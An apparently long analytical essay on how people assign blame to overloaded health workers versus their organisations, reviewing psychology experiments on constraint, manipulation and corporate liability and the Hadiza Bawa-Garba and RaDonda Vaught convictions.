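Even if describing an error as the system's did lower blame for individuals, that might not be a good thing. Parker and Davies (2020), in *No Blame No Gain?*, object to what they call the No Blame Culture in Britain's National Health Service, which focuses on systems and reserves blame for the most egregious errors. That culture goes further than the just culture Reason called for.

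According to Parker and Davies, defenders of the No Blame Culture argue that blaming individuals is unjust, because the system they work in is at fault, and unsafe, because frightened staff will hide their mistakes. Parker and Davies reply that neither argument rules out holding people responsible. In their view, a health worker is responsible for an error if they could have foreseen the harm and had enough control to avoid it. Blaming the worker also means judging that the error reflects badly on their character or motives, which is unfair if they faced serious obstacles.

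Parker and Davies's main example is Dr. Jackson, who is on his third day on a busy and understaffed ward. He prescribes penicillin to a patient without checking for allergies, and she turns out to be allergic. He knew, or should have known, that some patients are allergic to penicillin, he could easily have checked, and other antibiotics were available. They conclude that he is responsible, but that his colleagues should respond with compassion rather than blame because he was working under pressure. He might have to reflect on what he did or take further training, but he should not be punished.

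In the path model of blame, by contrast, an observer who thinks that Dr. Jackson should and could have checked will blame him at least a little, so what Parker and Davies call responsibility includes mild blame. They acknowledge that some people use "blame" in this weaker sense, but think it would not be unjust to blame an overworked doctor in that sense.

Parker and Davies also argue that holding people responsible would encourage them to report errors, since taking responsibility includes trying to make amends. Aviation is a difficult case for this argument, because pilots report mistakes under a no-blame culture. Parker and Davies suggest that health workers feel more guilt and shame than pilots do because they know their patients personally, but admit that this is speculation. Their argument about fairness to patients is stronger. Mary is owed an apology, and telling her that the ward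 was understaffed would be a poor substitute if the doctor could have checked her record in a few seconds.

Their argument works differently when the error was unavoidable. Suppose two heart monitors sound at the same moment at opposite ends of the nurse's corridor, and no colleague is close enough to help. The nurse goes to one patient, and the other suffers brain damage. She could foresee the harm but could not have reached both patients. If she had no good reason to go to the injured patient first, she is not responsible under Parker and Davies's own condition of control, so they and the defenders of a no-blame culture should agree about this case.

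Their conditions are harder to apply to an overseer who could have caught any one error but not all of them. A pharmacist, for example, might receive 400 drug orders in a shift and have time to check only 200. If one order in a hundred contains a dangerous mistake and she can't tell which, an average of two dangerous orders will get past her each shift, and at least one will on about 87% of shifts. If one of them harms a patient, she could have caught it, just as Dr. Jackson could have checked Mary's record. But she would have had to leave some other order unchecked to do so.

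Someone who judged each error separately would hold the pharmacist responsible for all of them, even though no pharmacist could have prevented them all. Parker and Davies can avoid this conclusion because they think responsibility requires sufficient control, and a little may not be enough. They do not think anyone can specify exactly how much is enough in every case. It would be fairer to judge how the pharmacist used the time she had. She might deserve criticism for checking vitamins before blood thinners, but not for failing to guess which of the remaining orders was dangerous.

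Parker and Davies complain that the No Blame Culture treats the system as if it contained no people with wills of their own. A system's people include its managers. If a manager knew how many orders the pharmacist received and could have hired a second pharmacist, the manager could have foreseen and avoided the harm. By Parker and Davies's standard, the manager is responsible, and probably has a weaker excuse than the pharmacist. Investigators who blame "the system" without asking who set the workload could excuse both the manager and the pharmacist.

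## Experiments that add a constraint or a decision-maker higher up

To test whether workload changes whom people blame, an experimenter could give all observers the story of the missed alarm and vary only the number of patients. The nurse would have four patients in one version and eight in another, and observers would rate separately how much they blame her and the hospital. The experimenter could also vary the reason for the short staffing. In some versions the managers would have turned down an available agency nurse, and in others a flu outbreak would have left nobody to hire.

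The following experiments changed facts that bear on how people assign blame, such as how free a person was to act differently and whether someone else had arranged the situation. None of them changed a worker's load, staffing or fatigue and then measured blame for both the worker and the employer, and none asked mock jurors to judge an overloaded doctor or radiologist.

### A hijacking with more or less room to refuse

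Woolfolk, Doris and Darley (2005), in *Identification, situational constraint, and social cognition*, tested how much less responsibility people assign to someone when circumstances force them to act. In their story, Bill discovers on holiday that his wife is having an affair with his friend Frank. Hijackers then seize the plane home, hand Bill a pistol with one bullet and order him to shoot Frank in the head, which he does.

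The researchers varied how much choice Bill had. Under high constraint, there are eight hijackers with four machine guns pointed at Bill, and they threaten to kill him, Frank and ten other passengers if he disobeys. Under moderate constraint, there are three hijackers, troops have surrounded the plane, and Bill thinks he could stall or turn the pistol on a hijacker. The researchers also varied whether Bill identified with the act, meaning that he wanted to do it. In some versions he feels no reluctance about killing his wife's lover, and in others the order horrifies him.

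In the first experiment, 72 students at the University of California, Santa Cruz, each read one of the four versions and rated Bill's responsibility for the death from 1 to 7. Both changes affected the ratings. The published test statistics imply that, setting the other factors aside, constraint explained about 7% of the variation and identification about 9%.

Some philosophers objected that even a man facing machine guns can refuse. In the second experiment, with 48 students, the researchers therefore added a version in which the hijackers inject Bill with a drug that makes him obey. He watches his own hand fire the pistol and feels like a puppet. Constraint explained about 32% of the variation in this experiment. In a third experiment, 48 Princeton students rated how free Bill was in each situation.

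| Constraint on Bill | His freedom to act otherwise | Responsibility if he was horrified | Responsibility if he wanted to kill Frank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate (three hijackers, troops outside) | 5.21 | 4.38 | 5.49 |
| High (eight hijackers, machine guns) | 3.08 | 3.11 | 4.81 |
| Absolute (the drug) | 1.98 | 2.25 | 3.25 |

Some of the Princeton students read a version in which nobody forces Bill, who buys a gun, follows Frank through the streets and shoots him. They rated his responsibility at 6.44. Ratings for a horrified Bill fell about 77% of the way from that figure to the bottom of the scale with the drug, 61% with the machine guns and 38% with the moderate threat. These comparisons are rough, because different students judged the unforced killing and that version describes a planned murder.

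Ratings of responsibility never reached the bottom of the scale, even when Bill's hand moved by itself. Woolfolk and colleagues suspect that some students avoided the lowest point. Some may also have meant only that Bill fired the shot, which is closer to causation than to blame. The researchers also mention Alicke's theory that observers start by assuming someone is to blame and then adjust for excuses. People who adjust from a starting point usually adjust too little.

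The moderate version is probably the closest to the nurse's situation, since she could have left the drip, just as Bill could have stalled. In the second experiment, only the drug clearly lowered the students' ratings of Bill's responsibility. They did not rate him significantly less responsible in the machine-gun version than in the moderate one. Only 16 students judged each level of constraint, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference, and the first experiment did find one. But people may make their largest allowance only when someone has no alternative at all. If so, an overseer who could have caught any one error but not all of them would not receive that allowance.

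Bill's attitude mattered as well as his options. Students held him more responsible when he wanted to shoot and faced machine guns (4.81) than when he was horrified and had a possible way out (4.38). Observers may also judge a nurse who was indifferent to having eight patients differently from one who spent the evening asking for help, even if neither wanted the patient to come to harm or could have reached the patient sooner.

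### What happened to blame for the hijackers

The students rated the hijackers' responsibility separately, on two questions with a combined maximum score of 14. In the second experiment, the hijackers scored 8.69 under moderate constraint, 11.31 under high constraint and 12.69 when they used the drug. Bill's responsibility ratings fell across the same conditions, so the students seem to have shifted blame from him to the hijackers.

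The result is less clear when Bill is reluctant. In the first experiment, people held the hijackers noticeably less responsible only when Bill both wanted to kill Frank and had a way out. When the order horrified him, people already held the hijackers highly responsible under moderate constraint, and adding machine guns raised that rating only a little. A nurse is more like the reluctant Bill than the willing one. If observers judged her the same way, a heavier workload might make them blame her less without making them blame the hospital much more than they already did.

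Students also didn't seem to divide a fixed amount of responsibility between Bill and the hijackers. In the first experiment, the correlation between the two scores was only −0.11, too weak to distinguish from chance.

The figures themselves can't be applied to a hospital. Bill shoots Frank intentionally, so under the path model observers should judge his reasons, and he has a strong reason in saving himself and ten passengers. They may excuse him because he chose the lesser evil, not because he was unable to do otherwise. The nurse's failure was unintentional, and her excuse is that she could not be in two rooms. Only the drug removes Bill's capacity in a comparable way, and no workload affects a person as that drug does.

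### When someone else set up the harm

Unlike the hijackers, who order a death, hospital managers who leave a ward short of staff do not want a patient to suffer brain damage. Murray and Lombrozo (2017) ran seven experiments, reported in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, to find out which features of an earlier agent reduce the responsibility of a later one.

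In one story, a tourist at the top of a Manhattan skyscraper drops a drugged pill into a coffee cup on the street as part of a plan to kill a man called Cedric. The drug makes a businessman desperate to kill someone, so he deliberately jumps up and knocks a table into Cedric, who falls and dies. In a comparison version, a pigeon accidentally drops a nut into the cup. The coffee splashes the businessman, who would rather kill someone than be scalded, and the rest happens as before.

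In the first experiment, 480 American participants each read one version of one of six such stories and rated each agent's moral responsibility, free will, blame and causal role on seven-point scales. They held the later agent less responsible when the cause of the act was a human manipulator than when it was an animal, an object or a robot.

In the other six experiments, Murray and Lombrozo separated the features of manipulation by varying, for example, whether the first person acted on purpose, foresaw what the second would do or intended the death. Participants held the second person less responsible when the influence was intentional, but responsibility fell most with "bypassing", in which the manipulator causes an act that no longer depends on the second person's own thinking and decisions.

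Managers who give a nurse eight patients influence her intentionally, because they intend her to take the assignment. But they don't bypass her mind, since she still decides which patient to see first, and observers can still criticize that decision. Fatigue might come closer to bypassing her mind than a high number of patients does, because an exhausted person may look at a monitor without taking in what it shows. An experiment that varies workload should therefore vary fatigue separately.

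Earlier studies suggest that the upstream party's intentions also matter. Phillips and Shaw described a government that causes a food shortage and a group of workers that then attacks a village. People blamed the workers less if the government had caused the shortage to manipulate them than if the attack was an unintended result. Feltz found that people held someone less responsible when another person had manipulated them than when a brain tumour had a similar influence.

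By analogy, observers might excuse the nurse more if a manager deliberately left her alone than if a flu outbreak kept the other staff at home. Her capacity would be the same in both cases, so it couldn't explain the difference by itself. Most overloaded overseers fall between the two, because someone chose their workload but nobody intended the harm. If Phillips and Shaw's result applies to them, observers would excuse them less than they would excuse people manipulated by someone who intended the harm.

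### Those who decide and those who carry out

Gantman, Sternisko and colleagues based the first experiment in *Allocating Moral Responsibility to Multiple Agents* on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. They renamed the companies and asked 144 online participants to rate each one. PetroCorps made all the decisions about installing a faulty oil rig, Severton installed it and Atlantix owned it. The researchers rotated the names so that no name could affect the result.

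| | Decided | Installed the rig | Owned the rig |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame, rated 0–100 | 79 | 61 | 46 |
| Fine, as a percentage of monthly profit | 75 | 61 | 49 |
| Share when participants divided 100% of the blame | 44% | 32% | 22% |
| Share in the real court ruling | 67% | 30% | 3% |

The company's role explained about 31% of the variation in the blame ratings, a large effect. But the ratings add up to about 186, so participants could blame the decision-maker without blaming the installer less. The installer was rated 61 out of 100 on its own scale, although this was only 32% of the total blame.

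In the story, PetroCorps also failed to activate a safety device that should have prevented the spill. Some of the 18-point gap between PetroCorps and the installer may come from that failure rather than from PetroCorps's role as decision-maker. Since every participant read about all three companies, the experiment can't show whether the installer would have received more blame without a decision-maker above it.

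The later experiments were about a chairman and a vice-president whose new business programme harms the environment as a side effect. In the first, with 56 participants, the chairman decides and the vice-president plans and carries out the programme. When the environment was harmed, their responsibility scores, which combined blame and intent, were almost identical, at 78 for the chairman and 77 for the vice-president.

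Gantman and colleagues then noticed that the vice-president had brought the plan to the chairman, so readers could have thought it was the vice-president's idea. They rewrote the story to make the plan the chairman's idea and tested it on 164 people. This time the chairman scored 73 and the vice-president 64. Participants thought the chairman should pay 66% of his monthly income and the vice-president 52%. The two experiments were five years apart and had different participants, so comparing them directly is risky, but in both, people held the subordinate largely responsible.

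The vice-president knows about the harm and carries out the plan anyway, while a reviewer who overlooks a mistake fails to notice something that another person or a machine has done. That ought to make people more lenient toward the reviewer. But they might instead be harsher, because noticing mistakes is the reviewer's whole job, while the vice-president's job is to carry out the chairman's decisions.

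Gantman and colleagues also cite a finding by Paharia and colleagues that people held someone less responsible for getting another person to do harm than for doing it directly. A manager who sets a roster and goes home may also be held less responsible because of their distance from the harm, particularly since they don't intend it.

### A boss who left the decision to an employee

People who make decisions usually have more power than those who carry them out, so the oil spill experiment can't separate the effect of making the decision from the effect of having power. Willemsen, Newen and Kaspar tried to separate them in an experiment that Ruhr University Bochum summarized in *Why the boss always gets the blame* (2018). They told 209 American participants about a business decision that an employee made instead of the boss. The boss and the employee both knew that it would help the company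 and harm the environment, and both said they didn't care about the harm. Participants still criticized the boss more than the employee.

The researchers concluded that a person's social role affects blame separately from their causal influence. This fits with Hamilton's finding that people expect those higher in a hierarchy to do more to prevent harm. But the boss in this story knew about the decision and could presumably have stopped it, so participants may have criticized him for letting it go ahead and not just because of his rank.

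When an overseer is overloaded, a manager's knowledge could therefore matter as much as the manager's position. The experiment did not include a boss who didn't know what the employee was doing, so it can't show how much participants would have criticized a boss for rank alone. It also doesn't show that having a boss to blame helped the employee, because participants did not judge the same employee acting without one.

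### Why jurors expect more of a corporation

The boss and the chairman are individuals, but an overloaded nurse's employer is an organization. *Responses to Corporate Versus Individual Wrongdoing* (Hans and Ermann, 1989) tested whether people judge organizations differently from individuals who do the same thing. In the study, 201 sociology students read a story about five workers clearing debris from a piece of land. Four of the workers complain of dizziness, and their employer tells them to keep working. The debris turns out to contain a toxic substance, and all five suffer permanent lung damage. The employer was "Mr. Jones" for about half the students and the "Jones Corporation" for the others.

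Acting as jurors, the students awarded the workers an average of $151,584 against Mr. Jones and $247,610 against the corporation. Most of the gap was in compensation for pain and suffering, which rose from $82,178 to $170,700. On a five-point scale from definitely not guilty to definitely guilty of criminal negligence, the average rating was 2.67 for Mr. Jones and 3.51 for the corporation. The change of name explained roughly 11% of the variation in total awards and 12% in judgments of guilt.

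The students' views of how recklessly the employer had behaved predicted how much they awarded, explaining 24% of the variation in total awards. They thought the corporation was more reckless, more morally wrong and more likely to have known of the danger beforehand, although it had done exactly what Mr. Jones did. Their estimates of the employer's finances did not predict their awards, contrary to the common explanation that jurors take more from companies because companies have "deep pockets". The students did think the corporation was more likely to have insurance and much less likely to go bankrupt.

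Hans and Ermann suggest that people apply a higher standard of conduct to corporations. One reason could be that a company has specialists and procedures that help it foresee harm. Another could be negative stereotypes, but the students' opinions of corporate executives' ethics were unrelated to their verdicts. Politically conservative students awarded less against the corporation, though not against Mr. Jones. Students rated the employer's recklessness after choosing the awards, so some may have adjusted their ratings to justify the awards.

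Experiments that varied a defendant's wealth directly offer better evidence against the deep-pockets explanation. In the first experiment in *Differential Treatment of Corporate Defendants by Juries*, mock jurors were more likely to find corporations liable than wealthy individuals, and they awarded more against the corporations. They treated wealthy and poor individuals alike. In the second, jurors awarded more against wealthy individuals whose activity was commercial than against those whose activity was personal. People seem to expect extra care from anyone who creates risks in the course of business.

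Real verdicts show a similar gap. In a review of research on deep pockets, Haselow, Despodova and colleagues (2026) cite Chin and Peterson's finding that corporations paid more than individuals, and governments paid more still. But governments also tend to be involved in different kinds of accident, so we can't tell from the verdicts whether they paid more because of their wealth or because of the type of accident.

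People who hold organizations to a higher standard would judge a hospital more harshly for running a ward at twice its own limit. The workers' complaints of dizziness in the Jones story are similar to a nurse's warning that she can't cope. The experiment suggests that people are ready to blame an organization. But each student judged only one defendant, and no employee in the story made a mistake that hurt someone else, so the experiment doesn't show whether blaming the organization makes people any kinder to its staff.

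Research on how people perceive groups gives some reason to doubt it. In an online experiment, 62 people rated student clubs described as either close-knit or loosely connected. They held close-knit clubs more responsible for what the club did (5.16 versus 3.89 on a seven-point scale), and the average member too (4.49 versus 3.38). But their ratings of members' responsibility for their own actions hardly differed (5.87 versus 6.04). In another experiment, 25 people watched animated fish swimming together or separately, and they did hold individual fish less responsible for their own actions when the fish swam together.

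Leaving aside the fish, these results suggest that someone can see a hospital as a single agent with a policy of understaffing and still think the missed alarm was the nurse's own doing. Seeing staff as part of a close-knit institution could even hurt them, if observers hold each member partly responsible for what the institution does.

### Whether observers notice an excuse

Most of these experimenters told participants the relevant facts. Woolfolk and colleagues even told students to assume that the drug worked. Outside an experiment, people must notice an excuse before they can take it into account. Isserow (2024), in *Situational Dependence and Blame's Arrow*, argues that people are bad at noticing excuses and so often blame others more than they deserve.

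Her argument starts from the idea that difficult circumstances can fully or partly excuse a person by reducing their control or awareness. In one of her examples, a jogger who has just heard that a relative is ill runs past an old man reaching for something on the ground. Her eyes pass over him, but she is too preoccupied to notice that he needs help. She has at least a partial excuse, because she wasn't fully aware of what was happening. A nurse who looks at a monitor while keeping track of seven other patients may have the same excuse.

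Isserow then draws on research into the actor–observer asymmetry, the tendency of people to explain their own behaviour by their situation and other people's by something about the person. In an experiment by Jones and Harris, listeners heard speeches for or against Fidel Castro and assumed the speakers believed them, even when they knew the speakers had not chosen a side. Kassin and Sukel found that mock jurors treated a confession as evidence of guilt even when they knew the police had coerced it.

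Flick and Schweitzer's research on driving is closer to the case of an overloaded worker, because bad driving conditions, like a heavy workload, make a mistake more likely without forcing anyone to make it. People who imagined having a car accident were more likely to blame the situation when driving conditions were bad, but when they imagined someone else having the accident, they tended to blame the driver whatever the conditions.

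Isserow acknowledges that the psychological evidence has limits. Malle's 2006 review of earlier studies cast doubt on how general the asymmetry is. It appears for bad behaviour but reverses for good behaviour, as people take more credit for their own successes than they give others for theirs. The asymmetry still holds for failures like the nurse's. Another objection is that people may judge others correctly and only go too easy on themselves. Isserow replies that listeners who infer a speaker's real opinion from an assigned speech are misjudging someone else.

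Her conclusion is harder to reconcile with the hijacking experiments, where participants assigned much less responsibility as constraint increased. Both can be right if people respond to extreme and explicit constraints but overlook ordinary ones. People are likely to notice machine guns but can easily miss a roster, and even an observer who sees the roster may not know how many patients a nurse can safely look after.

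If that is the main problem, a clear workload cue should help. But it may reduce blame by less than it should, because participants in the Castro and confession experiments already knew about the constraint and still didn't allow for it enough.

Observers can also excuse the error itself but blame the person for an earlier choice that led to it. Isserow gives the example of a driver who doesn't see a child because she is putting on lipstick. Not seeing the child doesn't excuse her, because she chose to distract herself. An observer might similarly ask why the nurse agreed to take eight patients. The comparison is fair only if the nurse could have refused without leaving those patients worse off.

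Hindsight makes all of this harder. Isserow cites evidence that people overestimate what others knew because they can't set aside what they know themselves. Anyone judging the nurse already knows which alarm came before the brain damage. She heard it on a ward where other alarms had sounded all night, and most of those had probably been false alarms.

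## Two convictions: Hadiza Bawa-Garba and RaDonda Vaught

In 2015 an English jury convicted Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a junior doctor, of manslaughter after a six-year-old boy died in her care. In 2022 a Tennessee jury convicted RaDonda Vaught, a nurse, of criminally negligent homicide after she gave a patient the wrong drug. Investigators found serious failings at both hospitals, and many doctors and nurses objected that the courts had punished one person for an organization's mistakes. Unlike participants in an experiment, the jurors and judges heard detailed evidence from both sides, and their decisions had real consequences for the defendants.

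### The day Jack Adcock died

Jack Adcock had Down's syndrome and took medicine for a heart condition. On 18 February 2011 his GP sent him to Leicester Royal Infirmary with vomiting, diarrhoea and shallow breathing. He reached the Children's Assessment Unit at about 10.15 am, limp and unresponsive. He had pneumonia, which led to septic shock, according to the Court of Appeal judgment in *Bawa-Garba v GMC* (Burnett, Etherton and Rafferty, 2018). Bawa-Garba diagnosed gastroenteritis and dehydration and gave him fluids. Jack's heart failed at 7.45 pm, and he died at 9.20 pm.

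Bawa-Garba was a registrar (a senior trainee) in the sixth year of her specialist training. She had recently returned from 14 months of maternity leave, and this was her first shift back in an acute setting. She was covering the assessment unit, the emergency department and the ward. According to the London Review of Books' *Short Cuts*, she was doing the work of two doctors because the other registrar was on a training day and the hospital had provided no cover.

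The consultant who should have been in charge, Stephen O'Riordan, was teaching in Warwick and had not realized that he was on call, according to the BBC's *The struck off doctor*. Another consultant had offered to help if needed, although she had duties elsewhere in the hospital. The two junior doctors Bawa-Garba was supervising had no paediatric experience, according to the Royal College of Physicians and Surgeons of Glasgow's *The case of Hadiza Bawa-Garba v GMC*.

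The unit was also short of permanent nurses and relied on agency staff. A computer failure delayed blood test results and deprived Bawa-Garba of another doctor's help. She worked for 12 or 13 hours without a break.

Bawa-Garba clearly had a great deal to do, but the judgments give no limit on how many children one registrar can safely look after. In the invented case, observers could compare the nurse's eight patients with the hospital's standard of four, but anyone deciding whether Bawa-Garba's workload was impossible had only a list of difficulties to consider.

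### What the jury heard about the hospital

In 2012 the Crown Prosecution Service told Bawa-Garba that it would not charge her. It reconsidered after an inquest the following year and eventually prosecuted her along with Isabel Amaro, an agency nurse, and Theresa Taylor, the ward sister. To convict, the jury had to be sure that a defendant's care was "truly exceptionally bad" and that it contributed significantly to Jack's death or made him die significantly sooner.

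The table pairs some of the prosecution's criticisms of Bawa-Garba with her defence, as Leveson (2016) summarized them in *Hadiza Bawa-Garba v The Queen*, the ruling on her attempt to appeal against her conviction.

| Prosecution's criticism | Defence |
|---|---|
| She did not review a 12.01 pm chest X-ray until 3 pm | She was treating other children, including a baby who needed a lumbar puncture, and the nurses didn't tell her that the X-ray was ready |
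| She did not obtain the results of the morning's blood tests until about 4.15 pm | The computer system had failed, and she had done her best to get them |
| Jack received no antibiotics until four hours after the X-ray | She prescribed them at 3 pm, and the nurses took an hour to give them |
| Her first assessment ignored obvious signs of shock | Jack improved after receiving fluids, and his symptoms were subtle |
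| She did not raise enough concern with the consultant at 4.30 pm | She told him about Jack's history, treatment and raised infection markers, and he had overall responsibility |

Her workload and the computer failure help explain the delays in the first three rows. They explain less well how she used the information she already had. Simon Nadel, a consultant in paediatric intensive care who gave evidence for the prosecution, did not think her first diagnosis was negligent. But he said that any competent junior doctor would have recognized shock once the initial blood results were available. His comparison is similar to the substitution test, and its result may depend on whether the imagined doctor is also covering for an absent registrar.

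The Independent reported that the prosecutor also emphasized that Bawa-Garba's care of Jack was "not just a momentary lapse". Jurors may find it harder to excuse a series of mistakes over several hours than one missed alarm. But a heavy workload can also last all day, so the number of mistakes does not rule it out as a cause.

The jury heard about the nurse shortage and the computer failure, but not about the hospital's own investigation, because the prosecution and defence agreed to leave its report out. According to Taylor and Reynolds's *Tragedy heaped upon tragedy*, the investigators found no single root cause of Jack's death and concluded that many aspects of the clinical process needed to change. The report might not have helped Bawa-Garba much, since it also criticized her errors, according to a BBC article reposted on a blog by eddyogunbor (2021).

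The trial judge, Andrew Nicol, told jurors they might think the hospital was at fault, but "must set those feelings aside". He said their job was to consider each defendant separately, not to rank everyone who might have played a part. After 25 hours of deliberation, they convicted Bawa-Garba by a majority of ten to two. They also convicted Amaro but acquitted Taylor.

An opinion piece in The BMJ argued that jurors struggle to understand how much a failing system can affect a doctor's decisions. That may be true, but the verdict is poor evidence for it. The judge had told this jury to disregard the hospital's fault, and the jurors had not seen the fullest account of it. They also could not blame the hospital, as participants could in an experiment that had them rate the doctor and the hospital separately.

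Nicol gave the conditions more weight when he sentenced Bawa-Garba. He noted that the unit was busy and could not limit its intake, and that she had not neglected Jack out of laziness or selfishness. He accepted that there might be some force in the argument that others shared responsibility. He gave her a two-year prison sentence, suspended for two years. Her later attempt to appeal was about whether her negligence had caused Jack's death, not about her workload, and it failed.

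### Suspended, struck off and reinstated

In June 2017 a medical practitioners tribunal, which decides whether doctors may continue to practise, suspended Bawa-Garba for a year. Its members were a surgeon and two laypeople, one of them legally qualified. Jonathan Cusack, a consultant who had supervised her after Jack's death, told them about the hospital's investigation.

The tribunal listed six wider failings: mistakes by nurses and consultants, staff shortages, computer failures, poor handovers, limited access to data at the bedside and no system for automatic consultant review. It found that Bawa-Garba's care had fallen far short of the expected standard, but in the context of these failings. It also considered that she had since practised safely for almost four years.

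The first item on the list was about other individuals, not the organization. Bawa-Garba's defence had similarly argued that Amaro switched off Jack's oxygen monitor without telling her and failed to report signs that he was getting worse. People who attribute an error to the system may therefore blame a colleague with less power rather than whoever decided how many staff to employ.

The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors, appealed because it thought the tribunal had wrongly revisited the criminal court's findings (GMC, *Our appeal of the original sanction*). In January 2018 the High Court agreed and ordered that Bawa-Garba be struck off the medical register. In *General Medical Council v Dr Bawa-Garba*, Ouseley (2018) reasoned that the jury had convicted her despite hearing about most of the hospital's failings, so the tribunal could not use those failings to treat her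 conduct as less than "truly exceptionally bad". In his view, the failings were the circumstances in which she made her mistakes but did not cause them.

Ouseley also considered whether she could have coped. He acknowledged the unexpected workload, computer failures and absent consultants, but said nobody had suggested that these were wholly out of the ordinary for a sixth-year trainee, or more than such a doctor could manage without making such serious errors.

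His argument from the verdict was weaker. The jury had taken into account what it heard about the conditions when it decided that her care was bad enough to be criminal, but it had not decided how much blame the hospital deserved or how far the hospital's failings should reduce her punishment.

The Court of Appeal overturned his decision in August 2018. Burnett and colleagues wrote that the hospital's failings had only ever been of "peripheral relevance" to her guilt. But gross negligence manslaughter covers conduct of varying seriousness, and Nicol had given her an unusually light sentence. If he could consider the hospital's failings when sentencing her, the tribunal could consider them when deciding whether to suspend her or strike her off. The tribunal's purpose was also to protect the public in future, which was not the jury's purpose. The court restored the suspension, and a tribunal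 later allowed her to practise without restrictions (*Bawa-Garba is free to practise again without restrictions after tribunal ruling*, The BMJ).

The Court of Appeal left the finding of gross negligence against Bawa-Garba in place, so attributing the failure to the system reduced her penalty without clearing her of fault. It may also have reduced how much she was blamed for her negligence, since the court accepted that some cases of gross negligence are much worse than others.

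None of these decisions could show how much anyone blamed the hospital, because the jury was judging three members of staff and the tribunal had power only over the doctor. The hospital did have to take more than 70 actions to improve, according to another opinion piece in The BMJ, but requiring improvements is not the same as finding the hospital at fault.

### How doctors and Jack's family reacted

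Many doctors were angry at the GMC even before the High Court ruled. In *The Bawa-Garba case, the GMC, and a “tragic circle”*, Cohen (2017) described senior doctors leaving the courtroom and threatening to quit the GMC so that it could not use their money to scapegoat trainees. After the ruling, doctors passed a vote of no confidence in the GMC and raised around £350,000 for Bawa-Garba's appeal. The British Medical Association, the doctors' trade union, intervened in the case. The Health Secretary voiced concern the morning after the ruling, an unusual step according to 7BR's *GMC v Dr Bawa-Garba* (2018).

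Many doctors could imagine themselves in her position. Pulse, a magazine for GPs, collected their stories of times they could have faced the same fate under the hashtag #IamHadiza. An opinion piece in The BMJ asked whether she should have walked out on her patients because the staffing was unsafe, or struggled on and risked a conviction. If leaving would have put the children in more danger, Bawa-Garba had no good way to refuse the work.

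Cusack, who had told the tribunal about the hospital's failings, also defended Bawa-Garba in public. In Pulse's *Dr Bawa-Garba was in a ‘perfect storm’, says supervisor*, he attributed the missed signs of sepsis to the pressures she was under.

These reactions fit Isserow's argument that people notice situational excuses more readily for themselves than for others, since a doctor who has worked a similar shift may judge Bawa-Garba almost as they would judge themselves. But doctors also had reason to fear prosecution for their own mistakes. Some of their anger was about the GMC's attempt to overturn its own tribunal's decision, which someone could oppose without thinking that Bawa-Garba had a good excuse. The doctors who joined the campaign were also not a random sample, and another doctor, Nadel, gave evidence against her.

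The physicians in the 2002 survey judged the nurse more harshly than the public did, but they had no information about her workload. Bawa-Garba's supporters knew about the missing staff and the broken computers. Their campaign is therefore some evidence that professional knowledge makes people more lenient once they know about the conditions. But it could also mean that doctors are more sympathetic to doctors than to nurses.

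Amaro's treatment makes the second explanation harder to dismiss. She worked on the same unit that day, amid the same hospital failings, and received the same conviction and sentence, but the nursing regulator struck her off in 2016. *UK Court of Appeal reinstates Dr. Hadiza Bawa-Garba* (Silva, 2018), an article on a socialist news site, reports that after Bawa-Garba won her appeal, the regulator said it had no plans to reinstate Amaro. Amaro's conduct was different, so her case might have ended the same way even with equal support.

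Jack's mother, Nicola Adcock, campaigned for the GMC to strike Bawa-Garba off. The BBC article reposted by eddyogunbor describes leaflets urging people to sign a petition calling for this. Jack's family may also have blamed the hospital. A parent can believe that a hospital was badly run and still want the doctor who treated their child to lose her job.

The government asked Norman Williams, a professor of surgery, to review how the law of gross negligence manslaughter applied to healthcare. In June 2018 he recommended removing the GMC's right to appeal against tribunal decisions and setting up a group to clarify the law. The government accepted his recommendations two months before Bawa-Garba won her case. These two proposals could protect doctors from harsher penalties, but neither would hold a hospital responsible for overloading its staff.

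### A wrong drug at Vanderbilt

In December 2017, when RaDonda Vaught had worked at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville for about two years, she was asked to give a sedative to Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient who needed to lie still for a scan. In *Will Conviction of a Nurse Increase Medical Errors?*, a post on a workplace safety blog, Barab (2022) reconstructs what happened from news reports and official documents.

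The prescription was for Versed, and Vaught typed "VE" into a computerized drug cabinet. The first result was vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles. She selected it using an override, which lets nurses take a drug without waiting for a pharmacist's approval. She did not notice the drug's name or a warning on the vial that it was a paralysing agent, and did not stay to monitor Murphey after injecting it. Murphey's heart stopped, and she died on 27 December.

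Vaught reported her mistake as soon as she discovered it. Vanderbilt dismissed her and reached a confidential settlement with Murphey's family, but did not report the error to state or federal regulators, although the law required it to. It also told the medical examiner that Murphey had died of natural causes. In October 2018 the state's health department, which oversees the nursing board, decided not to discipline Vaught.

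That month, an anonymous tip alerted officials to the error. Inspectors from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the public insurance programmes, made a surprise visit to the hospital. They found that its failure to reduce the risk of medication errors had put all its patients in immediate danger. CMS threatened to suspend Vanderbilt's Medicare payments, but accepted the hospital's plan to correct the problems. Barab writes that the hospital received no punishment for the error.

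A grand jury indicted Vaught in February 2019, the health department reversed its decision later that year, and the nursing board revoked her licence in 2021. In March 2022 a jury acquitted her of reckless homicide but convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and abuse of an impaired adult. She faced up to eight years in prison, but in May the judge sentenced her to three years' probation and ruled that her record could be cleared if she completed it.

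### Was Vaught overloaded?

Commentators often treat Vaught's case as one of overwork. The Nation's *In Criminalizing Error, We Are Doomed to Repeat Our Mistakes* describes a high-pressure hospital where nurses worked 12-hour shifts and trained new colleagues during a national nurse shortage. But the number of patients per nurse that day is unknown, as the article notes, and one nurse's workload can't be inferred from a national shortage.

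Vaught was distracted, since a trainee was asking her questions around the time she retrieved the drug. Distraction can make a person less able to notice a mistake, but it isn't the same as an impossible workload. Neither Barab's account of the trial nor the CMS findings he quotes suggests she had too little time to read the label.

The evidence against Vanderbilt was mostly about its systems. A nurse educator testified that overrides were common because an update to the electronic records had delayed access to drugs. Vaught said the hospital had told nurses to use them. Over a few days, nurses had used overrides to obtain 20 different medications for Murphey alone. The imaging area had no barcode reader for checking the drug against the patient's wristband. CMS also found that the hospital had no guidance on how to monitor patients after giving them medication.

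These facts would probably help Vaught on a substitution test for the override, because her colleagues used overrides too. They help less with the label, because a colleague who overrode the cabinet might still have noticed that the vial contained the wrong drug. The Nation reports that Vaught overrode at least five warnings and admitted to being complacent and distracted. But when nurses have to override a cabinet every day, they may get used to ignoring its warnings, including important ones.

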